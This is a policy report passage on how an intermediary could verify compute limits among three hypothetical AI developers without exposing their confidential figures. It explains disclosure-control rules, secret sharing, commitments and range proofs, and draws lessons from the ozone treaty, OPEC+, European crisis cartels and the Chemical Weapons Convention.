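- **The p% rule:** the second-largest firm could estimate the largest too closely. The office withholds the total if X − x₂ − x₁ < (p/100) × x₁.

The p% rule focuses on the second-largest firm because that firm can best estimate the largest firm's contribution. It can subtract its own contribution from the total, and the remainder is the most the largest firm could have contributed.

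For example, if three firms contribute 50, 30 and 5, the total is 85. The second firm can subtract its own 30 to get 55, which is only 10% above the largest firm's true figure. A dominance rule with k = 90 blocks this total because the two largest firms contribute 94% of it. The p% rule with p = 15 also blocks it, because the remaining 5 is less than 7.5, which is 15% of 50. With p = 10 the total just passes, because 5 is exactly 10% of 50 and the rule blocks only smaller remainders.

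Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p% rule because it measures the error in a rival's estimate against the figure the rival wants to know. The dominance rule measures the error against the total and sometimes blocks totals that are reasonably safe. Hundepool and colleagues also warn against looking at the largest firm alone. If two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000, neither dominates, yet the second can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first's contribution to within 2%.

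By these standards, the three firms' total of 100 looks safe. Birch's upper estimate for Alder is 65, which is 62.5% too high. But the basic p% rule assumes that Birch knows almost nothing about Cedar, and AI developers watch one another closely. A variant, the (p,q) rule, assumes instead that the second-largest firm can already estimate the smaller contributions to within q%. If Birch knows Cedar's 25 units to within 15%, it can estimate Alder's 40 to within 3.75 units, or about 9%. An office that wanted at least 10% uncertainty would then withhold the total.

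Recruiting more firms helps only if they are large. If the three brought in two start-ups that used one unit each, they would satisfy the five-firm condition in the former antitrust safety zone, but the total would rise only to 102 and Birch's upper estimate for Alder only from 65 to 67. Splitting Cedar into several subsidiaries would not help either, because the test has to treat subsidiaries of one company as one contributor.

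Hundepool and colleagues call it essential to keep the values of p and k secret. Suppose the second of the firms with 50, 30 and 5 units knows that the office uses p = 10 and sees that it published the total. Subtracting its own 30 units leaves 55 for the other two firms. Under the rule, the office can publish only if the smaller of those two contributions is at least a tenth of the larger, so the second firm can work out that the largest used no more than 50 units, which is exactly what it used. Keeping p secret is awkward for a pacing agreement, because the firms want to know in advance exactly what the intermediary will release. They could agree on the type of rule and let the intermediary choose p.

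An office may also publish a sensitive total if the firms concerned consent. Their consent would resolve the trade-secret problem, but publishing the total could still breach competition law.

### Repeated totals and moving thresholds

A total that is safe to publish on its own can reveal a company's data when combined with other totals. Suppose the intermediary reports that the firms used 100 units worldwide, including 70 in America and 22 in Europe. It withholds the figure for Asia because only Cedar has data centres there. Anybody can subtract 70 and 22 from 100 and find that Cedar used 8 units in Asia. Statistical offices prevent this by also withholding a second figure, such as Europe's, even if it would be harmless alone.

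Published totals can also reveal individual figures as they change over time. If Cedar left the agreement and the intermediary kept publishing totals, Alder and Birch would learn each other's figures exactly. If all three stayed and Alder opened a large data centre, Birch and Cedar could attribute much of the next increase in the total to Alder.

Yes-or-no answers leak more slowly, but they also add up. Suppose Birch knows only that Cedar used between 0 and 1,000 million chip-hours, and it may ask whether the figure is above any threshold it likes. The true figure is 290 million:

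| Threshold (million chip-hours) | Is Cedar above it? | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 0 to 500 |
| 250 | Yes | 250 to 500 |
| 375 | No | 250 to 375 |
| 312.5 | No | 250 to 312.5 |
| 281.25 | Yes | 281.25 to 312.5 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would reveal Cedar's figure to within 1 million chip-hours. The intermediary should therefore set the threshold before the half-year begins and answer only once.

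That does not remove the problem if the limit keeps changing. The AI Futures Project proposes tightening or relaxing the limits on companies' research shares as models improve, which would create a series of thresholds. If a company's share stayed about the same, passing at 20% and failing at 15% would reveal that the share was between the two. The half-yearly timetable limits how much the answers reveal, because ten answers would take five years and Cedar's compute use would have changed by then.

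### Why added noise works poorly

Statistical offices sometimes add a random error to a figure before publishing it. In a large group, this can hide one member's contribution while barely changing the total. With only three firms, an error large enough to hide any firm's contribution also makes the total too inaccurate to use.

Suppose the intermediary adds a random number between −10 and 10 to the total of 100. Alder can still tell that Birch and Cedar used between 50 and 70 units, so their protection is modest. But if the firms had agreed on a joint cap of 100, the published figure would be nearly useless for checking it, because true totals of 95 and 105 could both be published as 100. Hiding Alder's 40 units properly would take an error of about the same size. With 1,000 firms of similar size, the total would be around 33,000, and an error of 10 would change it by only 0.03%.

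Repetition weakens this protection too. If the intermediary published the same total 25 times with a new random error each time, averaging the results would cut the typical error to a fifth of its size. Reusing one error prevents this, but only if the underlying figure stays the same.

Noise is even less suitable for a finding about one firm. Cedar used 290 million chip-hours and its ceiling was 300 million. If the intermediary added a random error of up to 20 million either way to Cedar's total before comparing it with the ceiling, it would wrongly accuse Cedar of exceeding the ceiling a quarter of the time.

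### Computing a total without a custodian

All these rules assume that a trustworthy party holds the individual figures and decides what to publish. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for this party by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The simplest version for computing a total is additive secret sharing, in which each firm splits its figure into random-looking pieces called shares.

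The calculation is modulo 1,000, so only the remainder after dividing by 1,000 counts. To split its figure of 40 into three shares, Alder picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 812 and 455. It then chooses 773 as the third share, because 812 + 455 + 773 = 2,040, which leaves a remainder of 40. Birch and Cedar split their figures in the same way. Each firm sends a different share to each of three computers, run for example by a university, an accounting firm and the intermediary.

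| | University | Accounting firm | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's shares of 40 | 812 | 455 | 773 |
| Birch's shares of 35 | 120 | 604 | 311 |
| Cedar's shares of 25 | 507 | 918 | 600 |
| Sum of the column | 1,439 | 1,977 | 1,684 |
| Remainder | 439 | 977 | 684 |

Each body announces only its remainder. The three remainders add up to 2,100, which leaves 100, the correct total.

The university sees 812 from Alder and can learn nothing about Alder's figure from it. Even if the university and the accounting firm shared their numbers, they would have only 812 and 455, and Alder's figure could still be anything from 0 to 999, depending on the missing share. No amount of computing power would help them, because the two shares contain no information about the figure. All three bodies would have to collude to reconstruct it. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data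 Spaces* (2024) identifies this reliance on the parties not colluding as the main difficulty in using the technique.

The firms could run the three computers themselves. Alder would keep one of its three shares on its own computer, so Birch and Cedar could never collect all three. They could still find Alder's figure by pooling their own figures and subtracting them from the total, but no cryptography can prevent that.

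With the same approach, the computers could compare the hidden sum with a joint cap and reveal only whether it is within the cap. Comparison takes more work than addition, because each computer can add its shares alone, but comparing two hidden numbers requires the computers to exchange messages several times.

### Where people have used it

The first large practical use of secure multiparty computation was an auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts on 14 January 2008, according to Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*. Farmers did not want Danisco, Denmark's only sugar-beet processor, to see their bids, which would reveal how productive they were. But leaving Danisco out of running the auction was also unacceptable, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Danisco, the growers' association and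 a research project therefore each ran one of the auction's three computers, which were ordinary laptops.

The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Each farmer stated how much they would trade at each of 4,000 possible prices, so the laptops had to process about 9 million hidden numbers. They found the price at which supply met demand with about 12 yes-or-no comparisons, each of which halved the range of possible prices. In this case, the answers revealed nothing beyond the public final price, because anyone who knew that price could work out every answer.

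The organisers considered hiring a consultancy to hold the bids. That would have been expensive, and the parties would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who was liable for a leak. Alder, Birch and Cedar would face the same negotiation with an ordinary intermediary. The Danish design gave weaker protection than the sharing in the table, because any two of the three computers together could have reconstructed the bids. Farmers had to trust their own association not to help Danisco reconstruct them.

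A longer-running example measures the pay gap between men and women in Boston. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the method. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals and sends the disguised totals to the university. The random numbers from all the companies go to an independent body, which gives the university only their sum. The university adds up the disguised totals and subtracts that sum to get the true total, without seeing any company's payroll.

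In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the area's workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the 2025 round covered 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a statewide version under a law that requires employers with at least 100 workers to submit pay data.

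A smaller project in March 2018 used the same software to add up what nine companies spent with local minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the system's maximum of about 4.3 billion. The team raised the maximum without opening anyone's data, but the repair revealed that this company's figure was above 4.3 billion. The three AI firms would have to choose their maximum carefully, because chip-hours in the hundreds of millions would fit under 4.3 billion but a count of 10²⁶ operations would not.

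In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed a method closer to what a few large rivals need. After the 2008 financial crisis, they wanted regulators and the public to see the total risk that banks were taking without seeing any one bank's position. In their method, each pair of banks privately exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result. Adding up the published results cancels the random numbers and gives the true total. Their demonstration used public data on property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and was not a live system.

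The results of such a calculation can sometimes reveal individual figures, even though the numbers the banks exchange do not. Abbe and colleagues wrote that outsiders cannot reverse-engineer such measures to learn about individual institutions, but they also suggested computing a Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. For Alder, Birch and Cedar it would be 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If Alder knew both this index and the total of 100, it could work out that its rivals' figures add up to 60 and their squares to 1,850, so the two figures must be 35 and 25.

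The live systems mostly avoided this because they had many contributors. Their software would suit three AI firms, but three firms are too few to provide the same anonymity.

### Proving that a hidden figure is under the cap

Secret sharing produces a total, but it does not show that any one firm kept its limit. A Pedersen commitment can help with that. Like the hash commitments that Cedar would send each night, it fixes a figure without revealing it. Unlike them, it lets anyone add up the hidden figures. To commit to a figure x, a firm picks a secret random number r and publishes

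C = gˣ × hʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public numbers and "mod p" again means taking the remainder. Multiplying two such commitments adds the figures inside them, because gᵃ × gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ.

A toy example with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3 shows this:

| Firm | Figure x | Random number r | Commitment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Birch | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Cedar | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 9 | 13 | 8 |

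The product 6 × 16 × 2 is 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 23. Committing to 9 with the random number 13 also gives 8. So the firms could reveal only the two sums, 9 and 13, and anyone could confirm that the total matches the figures the firms had committed to. This would also catch a computer that announced a wrong column sum. Real systems use far larger numbers and choose h so that nobody knows which power of g it equals, because anyone who knew could commit to one figure and later open the commitment as a different one.

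A range proof then shows that a committed figure lies between two limits, without revealing where. *Investcoin* (2017), a design for private investing, cites an efficient method that Fabrice Boudot published in 2000. Alder, Birch and Cedar could use such a proof to check the one-quarter cut without disclosing their ceilings. If Cedar used y in the first half-year and x in the second, it complied if 3y − 4x is not negative. Cedar's figures were 400 million and 290 million, so the result is 1,200 − 1,160 = 40 million.

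Anyone can compute a commitment to that result from Cedar's two published commitments. Cedar then has to prove that the hidden number is not negative:

1. It writes 40 in binary, using a fixed length of twelve digits: 000000101000.
2. It publishes a commitment to each digit and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without showing which.
3. Alder and Birch check that the twelve digits combine to give the committed result.

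If Cedar had really used 340 million chip-hours, the result would be −160, which no string of ordinary binary digits can represent. Because the length is fixed, the proof does not reveal whether Cedar complied narrowly or easily.

Range proofs also stop a firm from entering a negative figure in a joint total. In the secret-sharing example, Cedar could enter 980 instead of 25. Because 980 is equivalent to −20 modulo 1,000, the total would fall from 100 to 55. A proof that each figure lies between 0 and, say, 200 would rule out the 980.

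With range proofs, Alder and Birch can check Cedar's arithmetic themselves without anyone having to see Cedar's figures or combine them with another firm's. This also suits the cautious legal design of keeping each firm's data separate.

### False figures stay hidden too

None of these methods shows that a figure is true. In the field's classic problem, two millionaires want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) points out that nothing stops either of them from lying. Similarly, Cedar could commit to 290 million chip-hours when it had used 340 million, and its range proof would still be valid.

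Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. An intermediary that read the figures might notice a suspicious fall in Cedar's, but nobody could detect it from the random shares on one computer. Lapets and colleagues report that mistakes in the Boston projects were often impossible to correct, so their team spent a lot of time training the participants. The Danish auction had no technical protection against cheating bidders, because its designers thought bidders wanted the auction to work.

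Abbe and colleagues argued that guaranteed privacy would make banks more truthful, because a bank that fears exposure has less reason to lie if nobody can see its figure. This may be right for a firm that lies only to protect a trade secret, but it does not apply to one that lies because it broke the limit. Abbe and colleagues accepted that regulators would still need random examinations and severe penalties.

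The remedy is to make the calculation accept only figures that come from records somebody has checked. In *SecDVA* (2026), a design for valuing private data, a party first publishes a commitment to its input, and the calculation runs on that committed input. An outside body can also check and sign the data beforehand. Applied to Cedar, this could work as follows:

1. Cedar makes a Pedersen commitment to the chip-hours in each line of its job log, and its cloud provider signs commitments to the hours on its bills.
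2. The intermediary opens a random sample of these commitments in the secure evaluation environment and compares them with the evidence.
3. Anyone can multiply the commitments for all the jobs that Cedar labelled as research. The product is a commitment to Cedar's total.
4. Cedar has to use that total in its range proof or in a joint calculation.

Cedar could not then report a total that differed from the sum of its records. It could still falsify individual records, but sampling might catch this. The intermediary would see a few hundred records but never the total, whereas an ordinary auditor usually asks for the total first. The check would still miss any compute that Cedar did not declare.

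Hardware might eventually produce the records itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed extra processor in a tamper-proof case that would count a chip's operations without counting any twice. According to the paper, more research is needed to make such records withstand someone determined to cheat.

### Using one secure computer instead

The firms could also put all three figures into one machine that runs an agreed program and releases only the answer. Confidential computing makes this possible with existing chips. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They placed an Anthropic model and the institute's confidential biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The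 enclave ran only test code that both sides had approved, and certified that it had done so. The test took less than two hours.

A single computer is faster than secret sharing and handles complicated rules more easily. Bogetoft and colleagues rejected a similar idea for the Danish auction because one machine would still contain all the data in readable form. Somebody has to install, update and back up that machine, and thieves need to break into only one place. Adding three chip-hour totals through secret sharing takes so little computation that the firms have little reason to accept this risk. An enclave would be more useful for checking the job logs.

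Future advances in codebreaking would also affect some parts of the system more than others. Additive sharing does not depend on any hard mathematical problem, but the encryption that carries the shares does. The Boston system used RSA, a common encryption method, and an attacker who recorded its messages and later broke RSA could read old payroll figures. A firm that broke the mathematics behind Pedersen commitments could change its own figure, but this would not reveal any old ones. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, which they did not name. The three firms should therefore be able to replace any one algorithm without redesigning the whole system.

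### A total, a verdict for each firm, or one joint verdict

The table compares what Birch would learn from each kind of announcement if the firms used 40, 35 and 25 units. The joint verdict is based on a shared cap of 105 units.

| Announcement | What Birch learns | What Birch still cannot tell | How to produce it without a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 100 | Alder and Cedar used 65 between them | Whether either broke its own limit | Secret sharing |
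| Alder and Cedar each kept their limits | Each used no more than its ceiling | By how much | A separate range proof from each firm |
| The group kept its joint cap | Alder and Cedar used no more than 70 between them | Whether one used more while the other used less | Secret sharing with a comparison, or a range proof on the combined commitments |

The total reveals the most and is the least useful for enforcement. If it were too high, Birch would know that somebody had used too much compute, but not who. A joint cap has the same weakness and also lets one firm benefit from another's restraint. If Alder cut its use to 30 units, Cedar could raise its own to 35 without changing the total.

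The joint verdict could instead be on whether all three firms kept their individual limits. If they all did, Birch would learn exactly as much as it would from three separate passes. If one did not, the verdict would keep its name confidential, but Birch, knowing that it had complied, would suspect both Alder and Cedar. That might be enough if any breach ended the agreement, but if only the offender is to face a penalty, the intermediary has to name it.

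Separate verdicts therefore suit the three firms best. A government could still receive a rough total for the public record. If the intermediary rounded the total to the nearest 50, an announced figure of 100 could mean anything from 75 to 125, and Birch could conclude only that Alder and Cedar had together used between 40 and 90 units.

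## How other industries have verified production limits

No group of AI developers has yet used an intermediary to verify a compute limit, but governments and companies have spent decades checking limits on refrigerants, oil, textile fibres and toxic chemicals, and they also had secrets to protect. Some of their methods would suit Alder, Birch and Cedar, but others relied on physical evidence or legal powers that the three firms would lack.

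### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and foam. It caps each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The caps fell in steps, and since 2010 countries have been allowed to make CFCs only for a few exempt uses. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements that don't destroy the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

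Companies report their figures to their own governments, and each government sends national totals to the Ozone Secretariat, a UN office that compiles them. Other countries can therefore see whether Japan, say, kept to its ceiling, but not what any Japanese company made.

*Article 7*, the reporting rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, required each country to report its 1986 production, imports and exports within three months of joining, or its best estimates if it had no data. The first ceilings were based on 1986 levels. Governments signed the treaty after that year had ended, so nobody could raise output to get a higher ceiling. The three firms' baseline has the same advantage, but it also has the drawback that nobody was keeping records for this purpose. Baselines still cause arguments. In July 2025 the treaty's compliance committee scheduled a two-day meeting for the first time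 since 2015, and the Ozone Secretariat (2025) said that requests to change baseline data were among the items likely to need considerable discussion.

A national total does little to hide a company's figures in a country with only one or two producers. In 1989 governments agreed that a country could mark its data as confidential. The Secretariat combines confidential data with other countries' data before publishing anything, and another government can see the originals only if it promises in writing to keep them secret. A 1993 United Nations handbook on the treaty has an annex of "non-confidential data". Alder, Birch and Cedar don't belong to a larger group whose data could be combined with theirs to conceal their individual figures.

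CFC makers had used an intermediary before the treaty. From the 1970s, Western producers sent their production and sales figures to an accounting firm, later known as Grant Thornton, which published only industry totals. Scientists used these to estimate how much gas was reaching the atmosphere. The totals became less useful as production moved to countries whose manufacturers did not take part.

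Governments now require audits as well. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives each company an allowance for HFCs and publishes it. Producers and importers must hire an independent certified public accountant to audit their reports every year. The European Union requires an independent auditor to confirm the reports of companies that sell large amounts of HFCs. The companies choose and pay these auditors, but a regulator can punish a false report. However, regulators need explicit powers. In 2023, a US federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the EPA's plan to put a tracking code on every HFC cylinder.

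Nearly every country has ended its declared production of CFCs, so the treaty has a very good record. Many countries were slow to report at first. By the mid-1990s the compliance committee had asked 16 countries that repeatedly failed to report to explain why. Four did not cooperate, but about half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before.

The worst known breach involved unreported production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues found that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, were falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The best explanation was about 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted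 using the gas. In 2019 scientists with monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China. China cracked down, and global emissions soon fell.

Air samples could not identify a factory, and investigators never located the source of much of the increase. It also took about six years from the first new emissions to a published finding. Measurements also conflicted with government reports on HFC-23, a waste gas from making a common refrigerant. Measured emissions reached a record in 2018, when reports from China and India implied a steep fall. After considering the HFC-23 problem, governments approved new reporting forms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*. EIA (2025) still recommended changes to import and export licensing, data reporting and the control of illegal trade.

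The treaty also exempts chemicals that a factory converts into something else, such as plastic. A producer could claim this exemption for chemicals it sold for other uses, much as Cedar could label research as customer service.

Compute leaves no trace in the air that would reveal what a firm is working on. The closest substitute for atmospheric measurements is data on chip supply. A few manufacturers know roughly how many chips exist, and if companies declared fewer, that would suggest some were hidden, although many chips are still hard to trace. Audits carry over to compute much better, because an accountant who can compare HFC reports with invoices can also compare chip-hours with cloud bills. However, the three firms' accountant would have no regulator like the EPA to turn to if a cloud provider refused to cooperate.

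### Oil production in OPEC+

OPEC+ consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and allies such as Russia. It has 22 members, which pump about half the world's oil, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*. The group sets its members' output targets in barrels a day, measured from each country's baseline. Companies could not legally copy this arrangement, because OPEC+ restricts output to influence prices. American courts have refused to hear antitrust claims against OPEC because its members are states.

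The OPEC secretariat averages production estimates from "secondary sources", meaning consultancies and trade publications such as Platts, so members do not rely on one another's figures. This practice grew out of old disputes over how much members said they were producing, according to Oil & Gas 360's *OPEC members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan*. The estimators track tankers, study customs and refinery data, and talk to traders. Every month OPEC publishes the averages beside the figures members report, so each government sees an estimate of what the others produced, while the details of individual oilfields can stay secret.

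OPEC+ members don't have to show their records to the outside estimators who track their production, but they choose whose estimates to use. They dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, in 2022. In early 2025 they dropped the US government's energy statistics office and the consultancy Rystad, and added three firms. Alder, Birch and Cedar would need a rule to stop two of them from replacing an intermediary because they disliked its findings.

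These estimates have exposed overproduction but haven't prevented it. In late 2025, Kazakhstan was producing 144,000 barrels a day above its target, an excess of just under 10%, while Russia was producing 101,000 below its own. Countries that exceed their targets promise to compensate with deeper cuts later, but they have often fallen behind on them.

Baselines have caused even more trouble than output. A country with a higher baseline gets a higher target, so every member has a reason to exaggerate its capacity. The United Arab Emirates and Iraq had expanded their capacity and wanted higher targets, while some African members could no longer produce as much as before. Angola left OPEC over its target at the start of 2024, after 16 years as a member, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*. Capacity is also hard to measure from output, because OPEC+ members had been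 pumping under targets for more than five years.

In May 2025 OPEC+ asked the secretariat for a way to measure each country's maximum sustainable capacity, and ministers approved one on 30 November. Outside experts assess capacity every year, and the results become the baselines for output targets in 2027 and beyond (Argus, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). The first assessment was to run from January to September 2026, according to the Ghana Report. MEES (2025), an energy newsletter, expected the change to help the group manage the market better.

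The secretariat chose an American consulting firm but did not name it. The firm will not assess Russia, Venezuela or Iran, which are under sanctions. A compute agreement that included a Chinese developer could have the same difficulty with an American intermediary, even if everyone trusted that the intermediary was competent.

OPEC+ planned new baselines for 2025, with assessments by consultancies including Rystad and Wood Mackenzie, but this first attempt to use outsiders did not settle the argument. According to Argus, disagreements about the process delayed the baselines to 2026 and then to 2027. In August 2025 the IEA put the sustainable capacity of OPEC+ at 47.9 million barrels a day, including Mexico, while the secondary sources put output at 42.4 million. The dispute mattered because members had about 5.5 million barrels a day of unused capacity.

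Basing targets on capacity also gives members a reason to build more of it. PE Media Network describes this as part of the purpose, because OPEC+ wants to win back market share. In a pacing agreement it would be a serious mistake, because firms whose compute ceilings depended on how many chips they owned would rush to buy more. Alder, Birch and Cedar avoid this by using past research compute, but a fixed baseline would eventually become unfair to a firm that had grown, and they would then face the same argument as the oil producers.

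Secondary sources would work less well for compute. Outsiders can watch much of the oil trade because oil has to leave a country by ship or pipeline, or go to a refinery. Using chips produces no such shipments, and outside estimates would be far too rough to confirm that Cedar stayed within its limit. They could still give the intermediary a reason to question an inventory that looked too small, with little risk of exposing confidential data, since the estimators never see the firm's records.

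### Plant closures in European industry

In the 1970s, European factories could make far more synthetic fibre than they could sell. In 1972, the ten largest polyester makers asked the European Commission for permission to form a "structural crisis cartel", and it refused. Eleven fibre makers signed a cartel agreement in 1978 that proved incompatible with European law, as Marx recounts in *A European Structural Crisis Cartel as Solution to a Sectoral Depression?*. They submitted a compliant version in 1980 and renewed it in 1982. The *Commission Decision of 4 July 1984* exempted the renewed agreement from the ban on cartels.

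In Hansard's *Synthetic fibres agreement* (1983), a British minister told Parliament that ten producers had promised to cut their annual capacity for nylon, polyester and acrylic fibres by about 480,000 tonnes from 1979–80 levels by mid-1986. The agreement limited only factory capacity, which an independent agency would monitor. It did not regulate trade between the companies or guarantee any of them a share of market growth. An earlier question in Hansard (1980) also mentions fines for exceeding the agreed capacity.

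The agency had to confirm that particular machines had stopped for good, which was much easier than counting sales. It could do this by visiting the plant, without knowing what the remaining machines produced or who bought the fibre. The Commission also barred the companies from exchanging each firm's output and delivery figures, even through a trustee. A compute intermediary that reported only data centre closures would closely match this arrangement.

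British producers had little left to do, because their plant closures since 1979–80 already met their obligations. If the baseline is set in the past, a company can therefore get credit for cuts it made before making any commitment. If Cedar had abandoned a big research project just before the agreement, it could have complied without further cuts.

On 29 April 1994 the European Commission exempted an agreement among Dutch brick makers, who also had more capacity than they needed. They agreed to close plants, with the remaining producers contributing to the cost. A brickworks is even easier to inspect than a fibre plant, because once its owner has dismantled the kiln, nobody can restart production without building another. In steel, *Commission Decision of 21 December 1993* (1994) likewise authorised companies to finance closures together.

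Regulators accepted capacity cuts more readily than output quotas because the surviving plants could still compete. Under a quota, a company that offers a lower price cannot sell more than its share, but after a closure it can run its remaining plants harder and take customers from rivals. Closures can also lower costs permanently, since the industry no longer maintains underused factories. By 1983 the Commission had said that it could accept an industry-wide agreement that only removed surplus capacity on a fixed timetable and otherwise left companies free to make their own decisions.

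Slides from a conference held by GCLC (2012), a research centre on competition law, still listed both exemptions as guidance. The benefits listed for capacity cuts included removing inefficient plants and spreading fixed costs over more output at the remaining plants. The slides also included a question about what would happen to those benefits if an agreement restricted increases in output. A pacing agreement would have that problem, because its purpose is to stop companies from making up for the reduction elsewhere.

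The Commission has since become stricter. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, struggling industries again asked for permission to cut capacity together. Oxera (2018) describes the Commission's premise that companies cannot use crisis cartels to remove excess capacity in an economic downturn. The BIDS judgment on Irish beef had already shown that the ban can apply to a capacity agreement even when the companies have good intentions. The fibre and brick decisions show that an exemption is possible, but they don't show that a new one is likely.

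How the product was defined mattered as much as inspections. In *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*, Konrad (2002), a member of the European Parliament, complained that the decision granting the Dutch exemption referred only to common bricks, while Dutch manufacturers made almost none of these and mainly produced the more expensive facing bricks. If he was right, the Commission had approved cuts in a product the industry hardly made. An agreement on "training compute" could go wrong in a similar way if most of the firms' research consisted of inference.

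The European Commission also helped by discouraging new factories. It had restricted government subsidies for synthetic fibres since 1977 and extended the policy several times. In 1984 it objected to Irish aid for a polyester plant because the money would neither reduce capacity nor convert the plant to another use. Three AI firms, by contrast, could not stop a government from subsidising a fourth developer's data centre.

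Closures would be less permanent for compute, because a firm that destroyed its chips could buy replacements much faster than a brick maker can build a kiln. If the firm sold its surplus chips instead, somebody else could use them for AI. Firms would also offer to scrap their oldest chips first, which they might have retired anyway, so the intermediary would have to measure lost processing capacity rather than count chips.

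The legal comparison is weaker still. Fibre makers were closing plants that had too few customers, whereas AI developers would be holding back capacity they could use profitably. Developers would need to justify this by the danger of the research, and neither exemption was granted on such grounds.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. The treaty has to let chemical companies make such substances while checking that nobody turns them into weapons. This is closer to the problem with AI chips than a ban on CFCs is, because inspectors have to establish what a legal product is used for.

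Companies report to a national authority, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them:

| Chemicals | Rule on quantity | When routine inspections begin | How a plant reports output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Each country may hold at most 1 tonne, for research, medicine and defence | At every declared facility | Exact quantity |
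| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | No ceiling, but most plants must declare 1 tonne a year or less | 10 tonnes a year or less, depending on the chemical | Exact quantity |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | No ceiling, but plants must declare more than 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | A range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | No ceiling, but plants must declare more than 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | A range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |

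The ranges are a simple way to protect commercial figures. A phosgene plant that makes 250 tonnes reports the same range as one that makes 900. A government overseeing the three firms could receive their compute figures as ranges too, but the ranges would have to be wide, because a firm's move from one range to the next would reveal more than a single report.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex limits who sees the declarations. OPCW staff may read only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must store confidential information in a form that does not directly identify the plant, as far as verification allows. Other member states can receive declarations but must protect them. A special commission handles disputes over leaks. The OPCW's director-general can punish staff and lift their legal immunity, but the OPCW itself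 is not liable for leaks by its staff. A company would have a stronger claim against a private intermediary that had promised to compensate it.

Inspectors also work under rules called managed access, which the treaty sets out in most detail for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one country can demand of another. The inspected country may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
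- log off computers;
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their residues.

An inspected party that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. The three firms should adopt the same obligation. For example, Cedar could refuse to show a training plan, but it would have to offer other proof of what the job was for.

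The inspectors' instruments can apply the restriction on samples automatically. A machine separates the substances in a sample and measures their molecular fragments, and software compares these with a library of relevant chemicals. In "blinded" mode, the software shows inspectors only the matches, so they do not learn the recipe of a commercial product. Inspectors have used this chemical version of the nuclear information barrier in real factories. The method depends on having a list of forbidden substances, and nobody could write a comparable list of forbidden calculations, because training a safer model and training a more capable one use much the same operations.

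Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023. In a typical year before the pandemic, the OPCW, which implements the treaty, inspected about 240 of several thousand industrial sites, so most plants went many years between visits. By contrast, three AI firms have few enough large data centres for an intermediary to visit every one.

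The most serious failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention involved undeclared weapons, which inspectors could not have found by visiting declared sites. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Its declaration was incomplete, and investigators later found that its government had used sarin and chlorine against its own people. Libya had also hidden some of its mustard gas, which was discovered only after its government fell in 2011.

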